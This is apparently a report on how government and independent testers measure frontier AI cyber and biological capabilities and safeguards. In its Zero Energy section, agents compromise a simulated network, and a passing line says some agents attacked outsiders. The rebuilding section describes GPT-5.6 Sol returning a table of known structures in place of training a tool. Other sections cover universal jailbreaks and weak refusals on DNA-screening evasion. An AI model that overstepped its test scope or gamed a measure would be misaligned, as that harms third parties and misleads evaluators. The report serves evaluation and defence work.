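The institute's puzzles include capture-the-flag challenges, where the answer is a hidden string of text. The institute has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Some tasks require the model to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, and others require it to break into a website.

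These puzzles are cheap to run and easy to score, so testers can test every new model on the same set and track progress over several years. In 2023 the best models could complete tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had started to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience, as AISI reported in its review of trends.

No model could complete an expert-level cyber task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at such tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% soon afterwards, up from 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news. The same article puts Mythos Preview at 68.6%, so the safest reading is that the two models are equally good at these tasks.

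A high score on security puzzles shows that a model has particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a web page, but not that it can combine them. A real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines, and the intruder has to decide what to try next without knowing whether a weakness exists, whereas a puzzle always contains one.

Puzzles also stop being useful once models solve nearly all of them. In September 2026, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a set of short challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on both network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If the next model also scores 100%, these two categories won't show whether it is better.

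### Time horizons

A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute uses time horizons to estimate the speed of progress:

1. **Time the tasks.** The testers record how long each narrow task takes a human expert. They timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
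2. **Run the models.** Each model attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.
3. **Estimate the horizon.** From the model's success rates across the tasks, the testers estimate the length of task it would complete 80% of the time.
4. **Fit the trend.** They take the most capable models at each date and fit an exponential curve to their horizons. The *doubling time* is how long the curve takes to double.

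For example, the institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model might take more or less time.

If a horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, after t months it is H × 2^(t/d). In November 2025 the institute estimated that d was 8 months, which would turn a 16-minute horizon into about 45 minutes after a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At that rate, which is the institute's latest estimate, 16 minutes would become about 94 after a year.

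Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted, so both trends may already be too slow. In May, the institute could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When the institute left out individual models, the estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. The independent evaluator METR has collected similar data on software engineering, which imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The agreement is reassuring, but the two skills overlap and the methods are much the same, so the estimates could share some errors.

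The bigger problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only six tasks in the institute's suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. The suite can therefore show that these models have long time horizons, but it can't measure their length.

The token limit makes this problem less severe. Without it, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit lets testers compare models over time, but it also leads them to underestimate what each model can do. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest range later in the year, its median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit. The time horizon is therefore more useful for judging how fast models are improving than for judging what an attacker could do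 with one today.

### The first two ranges

The institute built its first two cyber ranges for attacks on small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, from looking around to taking full control, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery.

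In March 2026 the institute published *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Each tenfold increase in a model's computing allowance added roughly the same number of completed steps, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off. None of the models completed either attack from start to finish.

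Mythos Preview did so the following month. The table shows how often each model completed the full attack with up to 100 million tokens per run. The figures come from AISI's April evaluation and its May post.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
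| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None reported |

Gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. The institute's own figure in May was three, which is probably the better one to use. Either way, a second company's model completed the attack within weeks of the first, so the jump in ability was not limited to Anthropic.

After the first evaluation, Anthropic gave the institute a newer version of Mythos Preview with the same name. A testing body that examined only the first version would have missed the doubled completion rate on one range and the first success on the other.

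Cooling Tower also shows how easily people can misread a failure. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment, so it never had a proper chance to attack that equipment. Its failure therefore gave almost no evidence about whether it could.

### Average steps and full completions

The first version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in The Last Ones three times. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Those averages alone might make Mythos Preview look only moderately better, and they don't show that it could finish the attack.

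An average of 22 steps doesn't show whether a model ever took over the network, because a model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's ten runs made 220 steps in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of them, which leaves 124 for the seven failed runs, or about 18 each. On average, the failed runs therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6's runs did.

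The average number of steps completed is useful for tracking progress, especially when models all have a completion rate of zero but some get further than others. The completion rate is better for judging whether an attacker could rely on a model to do the whole job. Neither figure fully measures the harm, because a real intruder might find something worth stealing halfway through.

Completion rates can also rise suddenly when a model improves only a little. Suppose for simplicity that every step is equally hard and that one failure ends the attack. To finish 32 steps in 30% of runs, a model has to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time. To finish in 60% of runs, as the newer version of Mythos Preview did, it needs 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would be hard to notice in a set of puzzles, but it doubles the number of successful attacks.

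### Zero Energy

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether models could find a route into a network where nobody had deliberately planted one.

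The network has separate sections for office work, management and research, each with its own user accounts and administrators. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for attacks (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The agent started with a computer full of hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. Its goal was to recover a scrambled form of the password of the research section's main administrator, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

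AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table also includes run counts from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
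| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That covers only the use of the model, but it is far less than a skilled person would charge for the same hours. The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out unfinished runs, which would make the model look slightly better than it is if it had been stuck in any of them.

How the models succeeded may matter more than their scores. Given the objective but no hints, the agents formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. Defenders can, at least in principle, keep out an attacker who depends on known techniques by preparing for all of them, but this is harder when the attacker does original research.

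A setup error also made the test easier for the models. The testers meant the agent to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and work inwards, but they misconfigured the range's router. This let the agent fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach the protected systems directly. The test therefore shows that the models could defeat the internal defences, but not that they could have got past the outer ones. The testers could check this cheaply by repeating the 12 runs on a repaired range, which would cost roughly $2,000 in model usage.

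The error matters less when comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed every time, so the newer models are much better at this kind of attack.

Zorz lists other conditions that made the network easier to attack or less typical:

- The models' cyber safeguards were off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results.
- No security staff or AI system responded to the attack.
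- One important Windows protection for passwords was off, because it did not work well on simulated machines.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The company had no cloud services, real users or neglected old equipment.

The absence of cloud services, which most organisations now use, could have made the attacker's job easier or harder, because these services bring both extra protections and extra ways in. Including old equipment and careless users would probably have made it easier.

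### What counts as a hardened target

The institute said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can, without human help, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

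Zero Energy is fairly good evidence that the models can do the latter, since they were given only a goal and had to invent some of their methods. It is much weaker evidence about real critical systems, because one simulated company does not represent the range of power stations and banks.

Irregular had reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in September. It judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This doesn't necessarily contradict the institute's result, because Irregular used different targets, and the institute's router error and disabled password protection meant that Zero Energy was not fully hardened. Testers who report that a model can or cannot attack a hardened network should list the protections that were running, because "hardened" can mean different things.

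### Networks without defenders

Sceptics object that tests like these make models look more dangerous than they are. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder and cut off the connection. In the first two ranges nobody was watching, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute itself wrote in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

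According to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, some sceptics observed that GPT-5.5 matched that model on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair argument against the most alarming predictions, but a weaker one against the tests, because GPT-5.5 has safeguards and criminals may need time to learn how to use a new tool.

A range without defenders can still measure change. If successive models go from 16 steps to 22 steps to regular completions on the same network, they have improved, however unrealistic the network is. The institute also responded to the objection with a harder, better protected range, and the newest models beat that as well. Anyone who claimed in April that the models could attack only badly protected networks would have had to narrow that claim by December.

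Undefended networks are not so unusual, either. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. The Last Ones may be realistic for an organisation that doesn't install updates or watch its network.

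The narrower claim about active defenders still stands, and some evidence supports it. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was much better than Sol at breaking into systems but hardly better at evasion. If that pattern holds, a company with alert security staff may be considerably safer than the Zero Energy results suggest.

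Much depends on how quickly those staff react. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, so it could start on a Friday evening and finish before anyone came back to work on Monday. A security team that works around the clock would have many chances to notice it. Zero Energy cannot show how often such a team would succeed, which is probably the most useful thing the institute could measure next.

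The tests may also understate the danger in some respects. The institute acknowledged that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the results, treated them as a reason for every organisation to reassess its risks.

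### How far open-weight models lag behind

As of July 2026, two recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tests, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Once an open-weight model catches up, safeguards and account checks offer much less protection, because people can run the model on their own computers. AISI's earlier trends report gave a gap of 4 to 8 months, based on outside data, but that figure does not appear to be specific to hacking, so it is not good evidence about whether the cyber gap was closing.

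The ranges overlap, and a lag measured on two models could shift with the next release. But even by the longest estimate, defenders have less than a year. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. If the 4-to-7-month lag also applies to difficult cyber ranges, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy would appear between early January and early April 2027. The lag might be longer for such a large jump in ability, so these dates are reasonable for planning but are not a forecast.

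The joint British and American assessment of 23 July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), likewise found the Chinese model Kimi K3 behind the leading closed American models. It used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether the model can turn it into a complete, working attack.

ExploitBench is closer to real hacking than many puzzles are, because attackers often race to use a flaw that has just become public. But it doesn't test whether a model can find a flaw or move through a network after exploiting one, so a low score doesn't rule out those abilities.

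The joint assessment is also more convincing than two separate ones would be. The US centre has an official interest in American leadership in AI, so a reader might doubt its finding that a Chinese model is behind. The finding is harder to dismiss when a second government's testers endorse it.

A model's lag behind the best closed models is only partly reassuring, because it may still be able to attack a poorly protected network. The National Cyber Security Centre attributed the lower cost of recent attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models", along with easily obtained hacking software and illegal resellers of access to closed models.

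### When a model solves the hardest test

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the models had beaten Zero Energy the first time the institute tested them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," he wrote, as Constantin reported.

The institute will have to build a harder range. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the institute estimates that the length of task models can handle doubles in slightly less time than that. If a team designs a range to be just beyond today's models, models will probably have caught up by the time it is ready. The team would do better to aim well beyond today's models and to start on the next range before any model has beaten the current one.

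A range is still useful for a while after the success rate reaches 100%, because testers can track the time and cost of solving it. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was already 100%, but GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median time by almost two-thirds and the median cost by about 60%. The institute also expects to test other companies' frontier models, and it could use Zero Energy to find out when open-weight models catch up.

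Testers can also make an existing range harder without rebuilding it. They could repair the router, turn password protection back on, and add people or AI systems that respond to alarms. They could then report how far an agent gets before defenders detect it, as well as whether it succeeds. The institute said in April that it planned to add monitoring and real-time response to its ranges. Zero Energy's automatic protection was only a first step towards this.

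Adding longer tasks to the time-horizon tests is more expensive. For a task that takes an expert 40 hours, the institute would ideally pay several experts to spend a week on it, and would gain only one more data point. It could instead use experts' estimates of how long the task takes, but these are less reliable, and errors in them would matter most for the long tasks it lacks.

Evaluators can also study AI on real software instead of simulations. The institute said in April that it would track how well AI finds flaws and tests defences in real systems. This avoids disputes about realism, and the flaws that models find can be repaired. It requires the system owner's permission and much tighter control over the agents than the institute had in July, when some of them attacked outsiders.

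Until a harder test is ready, the institute can say that the best models are at least good enough to solve Zero Energy, but it has no range on which they fail. Governments therefore lose useful evidence. When a model fails a demanding test, officials have some assurance that it cannot yet do the worst things people fear, which helps them decide how urgently to act. They should assume that GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise an unattended company network with good ordinary security. How it would do against a competent security team is unknown.

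## Testing biological and chemical risk and the safeguards against misuse

Government testers ask what an AI model without safeguards could help a malicious person do with biological or chemical weapons. Separately, they ask how hard the safeguards make it to get that help.

Testing for biological and chemical risk is harder than cyber testing in one respect. An AI agent can attack a simulated network from start to finish, but no simulation can show whether a person would succeed in a real laboratory, and no testing body would make a weapon to find out. Testers instead measure related skills that are mostly harmless in themselves and judge what the results imply about the risk.

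### Question sets

The cheapest method is to give a model several hundred questions and mark the answers automatically. The UK's AI Security Institute has two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best were ahead by up to 60%.

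That 60% is relative to the experts' score, so the best model answered about 61% of the biology questions correctly.

In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the independent evaluator SecureBio found that the model answered about 61% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly, compared with 21.6% for experts. That was only about three percentage points better than GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model did worse on two other sets. The gap between the two models was much larger on the UK institute's hardest cyber range, where GPT-6.2 Astra needed about a third of the time that GPT-6 Astra did, so a model's progress in hacking is a poor guide to its progress in biology.

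The US centre worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale released in October 2026. Its 600 questions are *dual-use*, meaning that the same answer could help an honest chemist or a malicious one. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50% and that the best reached about 67%. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), a Scale executive says the company keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

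The models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that refused every such question would be useless to chemists. More worryingly, the models were hardly more likely to refuse when they identified a risk. Their ratings of risk severity also agreed only weakly with those of experts.

### Long written tasks

AISI asks models to write protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for dual-use biology procedures. Language models score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential part is missing. AISI has also checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

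These tasks take longer to prepare than short questions, but they test whether a model can combine what it knows. Their scores also depend on the marker, and a language model might give a good score to instructions that look complete but would fail in practice, so the laboratory checks are essential. AISI acknowledges that making sure its automatic markers are reliable is still a major part of its work.

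The institute also tests whether models can help when an experiment goes wrong. Experts scored 44% on its biology troubleshooting questions. Models passed the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best scored roughly 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts. A year after models first beat experts on written questions, they also beat them on questions with photographs like those a confused beginner might take. This matters because beginners often can't describe what they are looking at.

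In 2025, models were weaker at longer tasks. For example, they could find the necessary genetic sequences in online databases but struggled to assemble them into a complete design.

### Comparing people with and without a model

None of these tests involves a person using the advice. To measure how much the advice helps, researchers divide people into two groups, give one a model and the other only the internet, and set both the same task. The difference in their results is called *uplift*.

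In one such study by AISI, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible one, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The ratio between the groups' success rates would be smaller. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, the other group's success rate would be 54%. The study tested writing a protocol, which is much easier than carrying it out.

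In a similar comparison in DualChem, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without help and about 48% with a model. With help, they did about as well as the average model alone on the benchmark, so they may have added little to the answers they received.

Trials in a real laboratory are the most realistic and most expensive tests. In a 2025 trial by Active Site, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks modelled on work with viruses. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. The two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. Active Site wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result surprised many experts, who had expected the models to help more.

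### Do written tests say much about laboratory work?

The trial is good evidence for sceptics, who argue that a model can do very well on written tests without making anyone better at laboratory work. Much of that work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement people acquire through practice. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), by a researcher with about 15 years in and around biodefence, also examines the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

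However, a lack of hands-on skill explains less of the trial's result than it first seemed to. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on one task in which participants made design choices on a computer before starting laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having made a correct choice, but the reanalysis found that only 29 had gone on to use a design that could have worked.

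Twelve of the 56 people (21%) completed the task, but only 29 had started with a workable design, and 41% of those succeeded. The original figures therefore understated how well people with a workable design did in the lab. The models had often given wrong advice about the design, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

The reanalysis shows that some participants failed before hands-on skill could make much difference. But the 41% doesn't show that better advice would have doubled the number of successes, because people who chose the right design may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

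The trial was also fairly small, with 77 people in the model group. At a success rate like the one on this task, a trial of that size could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points, so finding no significant difference does not show that there was none.

AISI's internal studies provide some evidence to the contrary. Novices with a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding may only mean that hard-working people asked more questions. AISI has published few details of these studies, so outsiders cannot easily compare them with the 2025 trial.

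The sceptics were right that written test scores exaggerated how much mid-2025 models could help a beginner. But the laboratory trial that showed this is not grounds for dismissing the risk from 2026 models, which give better advice, and someone needs to repeat it with newer models. Because a laboratory trial takes months, its results will always be about models that are no longer the newest. A testing body could run written tests on every model and an occasional laboratory trial to check how well the written scores predict what a beginner can do with a model's help.

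### Rebuilding and retraining biological tools

Specialised AI tools that biologists use, for example to design proteins, are a concern as well as chatbots. Some developers keep a tool's code private to control who uses it, while others release an open-weight tool after removing dangerous material from its training data. The UK's AI Security Institute published a study of each approach on 26 October 2026.

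In the first study, *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild three published tools. Each agent had training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, but no internet access. It received either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The table shows the rebuilt tools' scores on one measure as percentages of the originals' scores, averaged over three attempts.

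| Agent | Private chemistry tool: abstract | Private chemistry tool: full paper | ProteinMPNN: abstract | ProteinMPNN: full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6% | 100.7% | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8% | 99.5% | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7% | 99.2% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5% | 99.9% | 67.9% | 76.7% |

Scores above 100% don't mean that an agent built a better tool, because the agents were trying to do well on that one measure. Even so, all four agents matched the private tool using only the abstract. An attempt cost about $13 on average for that tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences. The researchers found moderate evidence that the agents remembered some of ProteinMPNN's public code from their training. Memory is a less likely explanation for the private tool's results, because its code was never released.

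No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score of about 100% was misleading, because it returned a table of known structures and didn't train a tool. Claude Opus 5's best attempt scored 60%, but nearly all its proteins lacked a feature that is common in natural ones.

The private tool was the simplest of the three, so secrecy may still help developers of more complex tools, though that advantage could shrink quickly. SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards later scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the ReproBAIT tasks. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that access controls on private tools could fail if agents can reverse-engineer those tools.

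In the second study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of a family of open protein models. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but largely preserved their performance on others. The effect was strongest for viruses that infect humans, and it grew with model size.

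But retraining a model on the missing data restored the lost ability, and for the largest models this cost about $80 in computing time. Filtering therefore makes little difference to someone who has the data and knows how to retrain a model, though it may stop people who don't. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also describes filtering as a way to slow or deter misuse.

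Earlier work on language models was more encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that models trained on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens. Both results may be right, perhaps because a protein model only has to see the missing sequences again, while a language model has to relearn a whole subject. A government should therefore be careful about applying a result from one kind of model to the other, especially since AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify an open release.

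### What only cleared staff can test

An unclassified test can show that a model explains a technique well. It usually can't show whether failure to master that technique is what has kept people from making a weapon, because much of the evidence is classified. People with security clearance can ask a model about the steps at which earlier attempts failed and check its answers against classified records.

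They can also judge how many people have the motive and materials to use a model's help. The risk depends on that number as much as on the model, and no question set measures it.

Even the questions in a test of biological or chemical risk are sensitive, because they would show an attacker which problems matter most. AISI therefore does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, which means outside scientists can't check whether the tasks are any good.

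Government experts can still improve an open test without revealing much. FedScoop reported that the US government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem and that its specialists advised on what the benchmark should cover. Scale's chemists could then write questions on those topics, presumably without knowing all the reasons for the choice.

### How testers score an attack on safeguards

To test the safeguards, red-teamers pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's rules prohibit. They nearly always succeed eventually. By late 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many malicious requests, in every system it had tested. A pass-or-fail test would therefore give every model the same result, so testers need finer measures.

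One measure of the strength of safeguards is the number of hours an expert needs to find an attack that works. Another is how widely the attack works, since a universal jailbreak is far more serious than a trick that works on one question. An attack may also degrade a model's answers so much that they become useless, so AISI looks for attacks that get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. After the developer fixes the weakness, testers can try again to see whether the fix holds.

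Of these measures, the hours a red-teamer needs to find a working attack are the easiest to misread, because they depend on skill and luck. Red-teamers may also have inside information and protection from account bans, so an outsider would usually need longer. But once someone publishes an attack, the next person needs almost no time.

Other evaluators measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives this figure for the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can raise their chance of success by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would give a 25% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 69% against Gemini 4 Neon. In practice, attempts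 are not fully independent, and a company might close the attacker's account before they have made that many.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that worked on biological misuse requests. On the second, the expert had to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

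This is real progress, although seven hours is still less than one working day. The comparison also covers only two systems, chosen from the best-defended area, so it doesn't describe the whole industry. Basic, widely available attacks worked on some other systems that AISI tested around the same time. Even on a well-defended model, it was often much easier to get answers to requests outside biology. Open-weight models were the hardest to protect.

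More capable models were not reliably better protected. Across a range of models, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI concluded that the main factor was how much effort the developer put into its defences, so pressure on a developer with weak safeguards could help.

The seven-hour figure is from 2025, and more recent exercises are hard to compare with it. For example, the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Anthropic's safeguards in 2026 concerned cyber misuse.

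### Weaknesses found and repaired

AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains that AISI works with developers to inform governments as well as to improve the safeguards. The best public accounts of the repairs come from two companies.

The institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. Each time the institute found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tried again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its rules, and some by retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

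By the end, the institute could still find universal attacks, but it needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings while developing the attacks. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have lost access before finishing.

Anthropic let British and American testers attack several versions of its classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found weaknesses before and after release. The company patched some of these, but one universal jailbreak led it to redesign the structure of its safeguards to resist the whole class of attack. This is probably the most valuable kind of result, and it took sustained work, with the teams in daily contact during critical phases.

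Official statements are vague about how many weaknesses the UK institute has found in total. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament. The permanent secretary's summary of the institute's work in DSIT's accounts for 2025–26 gives no count.

A total would be easy to misinterpret anyway. It could rise because safeguards got worse, testers got better, or testers began counting smaller flaws. The government could publish more informative figures without helping attackers: the number of universal jailbreaks found in each period, the median hours needed to find one, and the share that still worked after the repair.

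### Why a patch does not show that a safeguard is strong

A successful repair shows that one attack no longer works. It is little evidence about attacks nobody has tried, and the developer may have blocked only the exact version the testers reported. AISI announced its automated technique for jailbreaking the best defended systems five months after OpenAI and Anthropic described their repairs. The earlier repairs were still worth making because they blocked easier attacks.

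Retests can also be too narrow. In October 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers turned off, to see what the model itself would refuse. The model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in getting past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, whereas earlier OpenAI models tested this way had refused them all. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and the updated version it received a week later refused 100%.

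OpenAI fixed the problem before releasing the model on 17 November. But SecureBio measured the improvement on the same benchmark that had revealed the problem, so the model's perfect score doesn't show how it would respond to different requests, or to a determined attacker who rewords the benchmark's requests. The full system, with its classifiers on, had refused every request from the start, so the safeguards for ordinary users never depended on the model's own refusals alone.

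Testers can estimate how many weaknesses remain by having two teams search separately and then comparing their lists. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10. If eight are on both lists, the total is probably about 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8), and the teams have already found 14 of them. If only two are on both lists, the total is probably about 60, and the teams have found 20. Both estimates are likely to be too low, because some weaknesses are hard for any team to find. The British and American testers could try this when they work on the same model.

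Safeguards can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same questions on different days. SecureBio now regularly repeats a test of 542 biology questions, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models' results were stable between early October and early November, but the share of harmless questions one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%.

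A developer could make almost any safeguard pass a retest by having the model refuse more requests. Testers should therefore include harmless questions in every retest to check that the model still answers them. A fix that stops biologists from getting ordinary help may not last, because their complaints would give the company a strong reason to loosen it.

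## Producing reliable results before a release date

Outside evaluators usually get a few days to three weeks with a frontier model before its developer releases it. In that time they have to check that their tests work, let the model run long enough to show its full ability, repeat the runs often enough to rule out luck, and read the transcripts for cheating. A week is rarely enough for all this, so a testing body should decide in advance which checks it will never skip.

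### How long evaluators have had

Developers often don't disclose how long outsiders had to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the figures that developers and evaluators had published by spring 2026. The table shows its entries for 2025 and 2026. Some may be wrong, because an AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it.

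| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks, 3 of them testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
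| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US centre | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US centre | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Executive Order 14409 allows the US government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days (28 calendar days) is appropriate for most systemic risks. Of the evaluators in the table, only METR had that long, with GPT-5. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6.

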